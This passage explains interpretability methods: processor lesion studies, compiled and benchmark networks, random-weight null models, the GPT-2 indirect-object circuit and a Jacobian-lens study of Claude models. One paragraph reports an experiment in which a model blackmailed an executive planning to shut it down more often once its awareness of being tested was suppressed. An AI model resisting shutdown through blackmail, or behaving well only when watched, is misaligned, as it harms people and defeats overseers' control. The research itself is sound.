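The recordings looked much like recordings from a brain. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and found a few transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five transistors they displayed had any direct role in setting the brightness, though a neuron that behaved this way might pass for a brightness detector. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the recordings to six combined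 signals, one followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves up to 385 that mattered for some games but not others. If removing one of these stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

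No transistor is specific to one game, because each is part of a simple general-purpose function. Suppose Donkey Kong has to carry a digit while starting up and the other two games don't. Removing a transistor from the carrying circuit would stop only Donkey Kong, but calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would misdescribe its function, which is arithmetic and is the same in any program that carries. Transistors whose removal has no effect are just as hard to interpret, since some may matter only once play begins.

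Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. Neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules, as the chip can. It is also unclear whether trained neural networks can be summarised this way.

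The experiments also disturbed only one element at a time, which can have effects throughout a system. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* discusses them when covering the limits of this approach. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* concludes that interventions could not explain how the processor worked, but this is too broad, because Jonas and Kording tried only one kind of intervention and recorded only whether a game started. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also didn't copy activity between matched runs or test a proposed algorithm. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on recordings and removing one transistor at a time, but it provides little evidence about patching or causal abstraction.

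### Networks with a known algorithm inside

Researchers have the same complete access to a trained network as to the simulated chip, but they don't know what algorithm the network uses. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) asks how anyone could then verify that a method had succeeded. One solution is to build a known algorithm into the network.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. Suppose the program checks whether a text has as many opening brackets as closing ones. It needs a variable for each count and a step that compares the two counts. Tracr stores each variable along its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable, and each step reads only the variables it needs. Researchers therefore know what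 every part of the model does and where to find it.

This tidiness also makes compiled networks easier to study than real ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and measured the interaction term, or how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In 99 of the programs, it was effectively zero for every component and pair of inputs they tested.

The interaction can be nonzero when a step combines two values that both differ between the inputs. Suppose the clean text has two brackets of each kind and the corrupted text has one of each, so the answer is "yes" for both. Copying one count from either run into the other makes the counts unequal and changes the answer to "no". If the program added the counts instead of comparing them, the totals would be 4 and 2, and copying either count would give 3, halfway between them.

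Effects add up much less neatly in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with those from corrupted indirect-object prompts, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more, about 4.7, when they replaced only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A method that scores components one at a time can do well on most compiled programs and still fail on a model like GPT-2 small.

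InterpBench, introduced by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is meant to make the test more realistic by training networks to follow a known program. The procedure assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. During training, it replaces that component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalises the network unless the output changes as it would in the program. It also swaps the activations of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. The weights come from training, as in an ordinary model, but the procedure discourages redundancy, because a backup that kept the output the same when it should have changed would be penalised. A method can therefore score well without handling self-repair.

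### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of April 2025, compares methods on two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables. Its tasks include indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and adds a fifth, trained in the style of InterpBench to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit.

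On the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact model that the circuit closes. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards circuits that do the task well. Another is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, the first score would be 1.5, where higher is better, and the second would be 0.5, where 0 is ideal.

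The most successful methods were forms of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch instead of carrying it out:

estimated change = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

A gradient-based estimate can score every connection in a few runs, while exact patching needs a separate run for each connection. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between the two activations, so a refined version averages the gradient over several points between them.

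In some networks the refined estimate can be more useful than the exact effect. In the small network with y = min(1, h1 + h2), changing h1 from 1 to 0 has no effect because h2 is still 1. One refined version moves the input gradually from x1 = 1 to x1 = 0, so h1 and h2 fall together. The gradient for each is 0 until their sum drops below 1, then 1 for the second half of the change, so it averages 0.5. This method assigns half of the effect to each of h1 and h2, while exact patching assigns each an effect of 0.

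The table shows some of the indirect-object results. For the model with the known circuit, the AUC is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. For the other models, the table shows the distance from the full model's behaviour, and lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
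| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Refined, moving the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Refined, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Trained mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. The benchmark's creators suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. Attribution patching with average activations found the known circuit well but gave much less faithful circuits in the real models. So a method that produces faithful circuits doesn't necessarily find the right connections. But the known-circuit test used only one model with one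 planted circuit. Even random rankings averaged 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

On the variable track, a method has to find where a model stores an intermediate value from a proposed algorithm. For addition, this value is whether the units carry. They do in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying the right features from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. These are the averages across the layers of Gemma 2 2B:

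| Units swapped | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried digit | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 79 | 76 | 31 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 56 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 48 | 54 | 32 | 64 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 43 | 30 | 48 |

DAS did best on most tasks, partly because it trains its directions to maximise this score. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons overall. That comparison was fair in that the same training procedure selected the best features and the best neurons for each variable. However, the "neurons" here are the individual numbers in vectors such as the residual stream, so the result is not direct evidence about Cammarata's claims, which concern MLP neurons.

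On Gemma, no method scored better than chance for the carried digit. The methods may have missed the carry, or the model may not add this way. Apart from the model with the planted circuit, the benchmark compares methods on networks whose true workings are still unknown.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later in 2025 in which researchers submitted new methods to the benchmark. One team averaged the rankings of several methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this raised the area under the faithfulness curve to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the refined version that moves the inputs. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits usually matched the full model about as closely as the best earlier ones, but on colour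 questions in Llama their distance from the full model was 0.45, against 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. A third team scored whole paths instead of connections and got a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, on the same task.

None of these submissions has a score for the known circuit, so their gains are only in faithfulness. On the variable track, Arad and colleagues report substantial improvements from non-linear maps. Those improvements need careful interpretation because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match an algorithm to a network with random weights.

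### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also test a method on an untrained network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so if the method finds a learned mechanism in it, the method is wrong.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image matters to a network's output. The simplest kind calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for, say, "dog", and draws the most influential pixels brightest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look plausible after Adebayo's team randomised the network's weights. A map that mostly traced the dog's outline would look convincing even if the network couldn't recognise dogs.

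Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the exercise with sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

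In the largest model, the labels did about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The labels did badly only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. In the smallest models, the labels were clearly better for the trained networks.

A random network can still produce good labels because it treats the same word consistently. If "store" always enters the network as the same vector, the activations on "store" will tend to resemble each other, and an autoencoder can find a feature for them. To measure how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each one:

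entropy = −Σ p·log₂(p)

where p is the share of the feature's activation that falls on each token. The entropy is 0 bits if the feature responds only to "store" and 2 bits if it responds equally to four words. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low.

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network does perform a simple computation, which the autoencoder may describe correctly. The labels may therefore be accurate, but that isn't evidence that training produced the features.

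### From the dead salmon to random BERT

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated measurements will look significant by chance.

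The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, tested on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its layers correlated with whether a review was positive. These correlations were weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. A probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing, which is a different problem. Words such as "excellent" affect the activations even after passing through random layers, so the probe may find real information about sentiment that comes from the input words and not from the network's processing.

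Comparing the probe with guessing is therefore too lenient. The paper proposes running the same method on B random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Using 100 random versions, the paper found that sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but their improvement over random BERT was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

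The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the word vectors. To isolate the word vectors' contribution, a third experiment kept those of a trained Pythia model and randomised only the later layers. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance using the word vectors alone. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, but rose slightly in the trained network. The trained layers therefore added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

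### Four kinds of failure

Random BERT combines two of the four kinds of failure the paper distinguishes. The small two-input network can illustrate two of the four.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A researcher tests 1,000 unrelated neurons and reports the 50 that pass a 5% threshold | Corrections for multiple tests, and repeated runs |
| Misspecification | A linear probe looks for a property stored in whether two numbers have the same sign | Reporting how badly the best available explanation fits |
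| Non-identifiability | h1 alone and h2 alone each reproduce the output | Narrower rules for explanations, or more varied interventions |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe reads x2 from h3, and the researcher concludes that the network uses x2 | Null models that separate the claim from simpler alternatives |

The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem and traces it to two sources. One, underspecification, mainly affects predictive methods, such as probes, autoencoders and saliency maps. Many explanations can fit the same recordings or outputs, so the method's built-in biases determine which one the researcher gets. For example, researchers have altered images so that the network's output stays the same but the saliency map changes completely. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting the size of a probe.

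Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods, such as ablation and circuit discovery. The difficulty comes from redundant routes in the network itself, like h1 and h2 in the small network. Allowing only the smallest explanations doesn't help, because those two units tie, and no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

More varied interventions help rule out incomplete circuits. If x1 is 0 and a researcher sets h1 to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only h2 predicts 0 because it leaves out h1, so this test eliminates it. Setting h2 to 1 eliminates the other single-unit circuit in the same way, and only the circuit with both units remains. But this works because we already know the routes. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

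The two sources can also overlap, as they do when a researcher uses a very flexible alignment map in a causal test.

### Choosing a null model

Different null models test different claims. A network with fully random weights shows what the architecture and the text can produce without training. Keeping the word vectors and randomising everything else shows what the later layers add, while randomising a single block tests that block's contribution. Rotating the activations at random preserves everything a linear probe could read but scrambles the individual neurons, so it can test a claim that particular neurons matter. The paper also suggests shuffled labels, which show how much a method can fit by chance, and partly trained versions of the network. Several of these controls need at most one extra run of the network, so the computation required is a poor reason to omit them.

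A null model can rule out only the alternative it was built to represent. If a probe does better on the trained network than on every random network, training has probably made the information easier to read, but later layers may still not use it. A null model also can't resolve overdetermination, because h1 alone and h2 alone are both incomplete circuits, yet each would easily outperform circuits from most random networks.

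## How the methods are combined

Every method leaves some questions open, so researchers who want to explain a whole mechanism apply several methods to the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this with attention heads when they worked out the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers did it with directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

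### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven roles. The table lists the roles roughly in the order they act on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Role | Heads | Acts at | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" from the word before |
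| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records where it is |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Supplies the same information by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Reads this information and reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
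| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Takes over from the name movers if they are removed |

They found the heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits and working backwards. At each stage they used path patching to look for heads that directly affect a part they had already found. To test whether head A directly affects a later part B, they did the following:

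1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved the activations.
2. They ran it on the original again, giving A its activation from the other sentence and holding every other head at its original value. They recorded what B would now receive.
3. They ran it on the original once more, gave B this recorded input, let everything after B recompute, and measured the logit difference.

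Without the second step, a change in A could reach B through any head in between. The MLPs are still recomputed, so an effect labeled "direct" can pass through them.

When B was the final residual stream, three heads stood out because patching them lowered the logit difference. One was L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from 0). Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. Path patching had therefore identified heads that affect the answer, but not what they do.

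The attention patterns suggested that the three helpful heads copy names. At the last word, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. But a correlation within one kind of sentence can't show whether these heads would copy any name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues examined the weights. They took the activation at a name early in the network, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads also attended to names, but their output lowered the names' logits. When the sign of their output was reversed, they passed the same test 98% of the time.

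Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues named these four the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject).

These heads could carry the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but changes the position of its first occurrence. This took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Using unrelated names in the original positions lowered it only to 2.45. A simple formula fits all the combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

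logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·N

P is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. N is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. The network mostly avoids a position in the sentence rather than a name, even though the rule "drop any name that occurs twice" also gives the right answers. Ablating the S-inhibition heads could not have shown this, because it removes the position and name information together.

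Wang and colleagues then traced back one more stage, to the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did this to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that these heads supply the position.

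How they supply it is less clear. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, and the two main ones in this circuit did so on random text. In the indirect-object task, their output instead helps locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. They also didn't check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads copy positions, and they couldn't explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns or what the MLPs contribute.

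### What group knockouts added

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers together to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching to find other heads that now affected the answer directly, and chose eight of these as backup name movers, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of 2%. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and the other four varied, including one that mostly copied "John".

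Larger searches showed that the account was still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of the circuit, or all the heads with one role, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found one whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The subsets found this way usually mixed heads from several roles, so the roles don't explain the failure.

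The account led to a correct prediction about new text. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it favor the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control passage with an extra "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't responsible. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these passages, which the original analysis doesn't cover.

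### A re-analysis of the same heads

In 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions on 1,000 sentence pairs. As before, the corrupted sentences had three unrelated names. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. The table shows five heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
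| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks only twelfth by noising. In the denoising run, the text is about three other people and nothing else promotes "Mary", so L9H9's clean output has a large effect. In the noising run, other heads still promote "Mary", and later heads can react to the change in L9H9, so the logit difference falls by only 0.294. Noising L9H6, a name mover, even raises the logit difference, so a researcher who used only this test would conclude that the head harms performance. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake because path patching held the other heads fixed.

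The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Noising ranks L8H6 and L5H5 first and second, but the denoising effects of these heads are close to zero. Their clean output affects which position the name movers attend to, but the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy. The noising and denoising rankings each leave out heads that belong in the circuit.

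The re-analysis also changes the account of the backup heads. If they take over when the name movers are knocked out, their noising effects should grow. The effect hardly changed for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. It changed more for some other backups, including L10H2, where it grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2, which went from harming performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The negative head L10H7 changed more than any of the backups, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the apparent backup may therefore come from a negative head that stops suppressing "Mary".

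Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects and replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects using activations from one other sentence. Even so, "backup" now looks like a poor description of several heads, because they contribute about as much in the intact model as in the damaged one.

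### Why removing every head does less damage

Interactions also explain why replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted sentence lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of the circuit's heads alone. Attention heads are the only parts that carry information between words, so replacing all their outputs removes everything the last position has received about "Mary" and "John". On average, the model should then have no preference between the two names.

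Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. This is more than the original lead for "Mary", so the logit for "John" must end up about 1.1 higher. The other 118 heads still receive the original sentence, and without the circuit they shift the output towards the wrong name.

The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and removing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, removing them raises it by 1.08. If the effects of the two groups simply added up, removing both would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.5 smaller, and this shortfall is the cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model. Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result was not due to a few odd sentences.

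These results weaken the case for treating the circuit as a separate mechanism inside the model, but not the evidence that the name movers copy names or that the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention. The heads outside the circuit also affect the measurements, so neither 3.68 nor 4.75 can be called "the importance of the circuit" without saying what those other heads are doing.

### The Jacobian lens

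Wang and colleagues started with heads that affect the answer and then worked out what information those heads carry. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reverses this order by starting with a method for reading activations and then testing whether the model uses what the researchers read.

The study's method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when a researcher slightly changes each number in another. Here it describes how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects the final-layer residual stream, at the same position and later ones. The researchers calculated this for a thousand prompts and averaged:

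J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

They then converted the result to token scores in the usual way:

lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(J·h))

If J leaves its input unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens. The researchers found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's answer, tended to skip intermediate steps and give that answer. J is derived from measured effects rather than trained to match the answer.

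The averaging favours directions that usually make a word more likely. Suppose a small change along one direction raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 in every prompt, while a small change along another raises it by 3 in one prompt out of a hundred and does nothing in the rest. The averages are 0.3 and 0.03, so the lens associates the first direction with "spider" much more strongly.

Although the lens is built from causal effects, reading an activation with it is still observation. Those effects are averaged over many texts, so they show what a direction usually does, and the model may not use the direction that way in the text being studied.

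The readings look a lot like unspoken thoughts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readings from Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. When researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared as it copied. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in these tests, so the sentence itself didn't produce it.

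### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchanged them. Each token has its own direction in the lens. They measured how much of the "spider" direction and how much of the "ant" direction the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest alone. If s and a are the two amounts, and v_spider and v_ant the two directions, then

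h′ = h + (s − a)·(v_ant − v_spider)

After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the apparent intermediate step would not be real. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at different layers. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

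They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's representation of a concept. They built vectors without the lens by averaging activations over prompts about the concept and subtracting a baseline. They then split each vector into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately in two tests. In one test the model had to name an item it had thought of, and in the other it had to answer a two-step question.

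| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five | New two-step answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part made up only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. Most of what a decoder could find therefore had little effect on the answers. The last row also partly explains the remainder's effect, because the remainder mostly worked by making later layers write the concept back into the lens directions.

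The researchers chose lens directions because changes along them tend to affect the model's output, so it isn't surprising that swapping them changes the item in its answer. They acknowledge that some relationship with the model's reports is built in. This makes the first column weaker evidence than the two-step questions, where defining a direction by its effect on the word "ant" gives no reason to expect that it would produce "6".

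The swaps also failed fairly often. To test whether one direction could serve several purposes, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" and then asked about the capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers without these directions, or it may represent small numbers with directions that don't match single tokens.

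### Present in two tasks, used in one

The most informative experiment changed the task while keeping the information the same. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language. In some versions, the model had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, such as naming an author who wrote in that language. In others, it had to continue the passage or say whether the language changed partway through. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in each case.

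Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers in the first two tasks almost every time. For example, the named author changed from García Márquez to Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. A probe would have found "Spanish" in all four tasks, and an ablation on only one task would have been misleading about the others.

In a second experiment, the model had to continue a passage with lines of a certain width. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one example, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks. The model must have some record of line length in both cases, so an empty lens reading doesn't mean the information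 is missing.

These results support the claim that the model uses lens directions for some tasks but not others. They don't show what determines when it uses them, or what mechanism continues the Spanish text. The tests also used only eight passages for languages and eleven for line lengths.

### Removing what the lens can read

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, because removing those would directly block the answer. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. The model's next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

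Across fourteen tasks, the model still did well at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers within a text. It scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped less when it could write out its working. The researchers think the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in these directions.

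The removal shows that these directions are important for some tasks, but it is weaker evidence that those tasks share a special mechanism. Most of the unimpaired tasks require a choice or a short extract, while most of the impaired ones require the model to produce something new, and tasks of that kind may be easier to disrupt. Finding another set of directions whose removal has the reverse effect would help, as in lesion studies. The Spanish passages avoid much of this problem because continuing a passage in fluent Spanish is also free writing, and the model could still do it after the swap.

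Removing a narrower set of directions tests a more specific claim. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's recognition of the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still declined in the other 167 cases.

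### An order of inference

In November 2026 Hu and colleagues proposed an order in which researchers might draw conclusions like these. Before anything else, they should ask how much a result depends on the way they measured it. L9H9 is a good example, since its effect is 2.575 or 0.294 depending on the direction of patching. Hu and colleagues then set out five principles:

1. Treat the chosen unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
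2. Separate the information a network represents from the information it uses.
3. Separate a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Separate the roles of components from the way they are organised.
5. Look for what stays constant across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the unit.

They don't insist on this sequence. A study may cover only some of the principles and return to earlier ones as evidence comes in. Neither of these investigations followed the list in order.

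Wang and colleagues chose attention heads as their unit of analysis at the start and did not test another. Heads suit a task that depends on moving names between positions, but the model also needs its later MLPs to do the task, so an account made only of heads can't be the whole mechanism. The Anthropic study came closer to what Hu and colleagues recommend, because it split independently built concept vectors and compared the parts. It also produced evidence against its own unit, the lens direction. In the early part of the range where the lens works, the MLPs amplified some sparse autoencoder features more strongly than they amplified lens directions. Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses, partly because it is limited to concepts that fit in one token.

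The Anthropic study followed the proposed order, first reading "Spanish" to show that the model represented it, then swapping it to test whether the model used it. Wang and colleagues worked in reverse, first finding heads that affected the answer and then asking what information those heads carried. This kept them from building an explanation on information the model ignores. But they could initially find only heads with a large individual effect, so they needed the group knockouts to find the others.

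Taking readings first is also risky because researchers may be tempted to stop there, and interventions don't always support a reading, as in the Jacobian-lens case that Aswal and colleagues cite. Some findings in the Anthropic study rest on readings alone. For example, after Claude was trained to act as an assistant, the lens often showed "damn" when the model failed to obey an instruction not to think about something. The researchers call their interpretation tentative because they haven't shown that the failure itself causes the reading.

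**Relevance and role.** Hu and colleagues say that to move from "this head matters" to "this head does X", researchers should state the proposed operation and derive predictions that a rival explanation would not make. The experiment on names and positions does this well, because reversing the positions would have had no effect if the S-inhibition heads carried only the repeated name. The role of the duplicate-token heads has less support, because the evidence comes from attention patterns and one of the patching experiments. For the lens directions, the closest equivalent is the swap from "France" to "China", because the proposed role implies a different answer to each question. The many failures suggest the proposed role holds for only some concepts.

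Because path patching tests one connection at a time, it showed Wang and colleagues much of how the heads were connected as well as what they did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found independent support for these connections. If the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act through the S-inhibition heads, removing a head from either group should make heads in the other matter less. This was true of all 36 pairs made up of one head from each group. Removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 also halved the harm done by the negative name movers, a connection that Wang and colleagues had not emphasised.

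The Anthropic study's title describes the lens directions as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many separate processes can read. To support this, the researchers examined the model's weights. In the relevant layers, MLPs amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copied lens directions between positions with unusual accuracy. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model reported concepts they had inserted 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

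This is good evidence that the model passes the information around widely. It doesn't identify which components read "spider" and produce "8", so the account links the two without describing how the model gets from one to the other. The researchers also say they have not shown separate processes competing for access, which the neuroscientific theory requires.

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm across training and model size while the components changed. This suggests that the sequence of steps is a better unit of explanation than the list of 26 heads. The heads' roles can also vary between sentences. For 22 of the heads, the denoising effect varied between sentence pairs by more than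 its average size.

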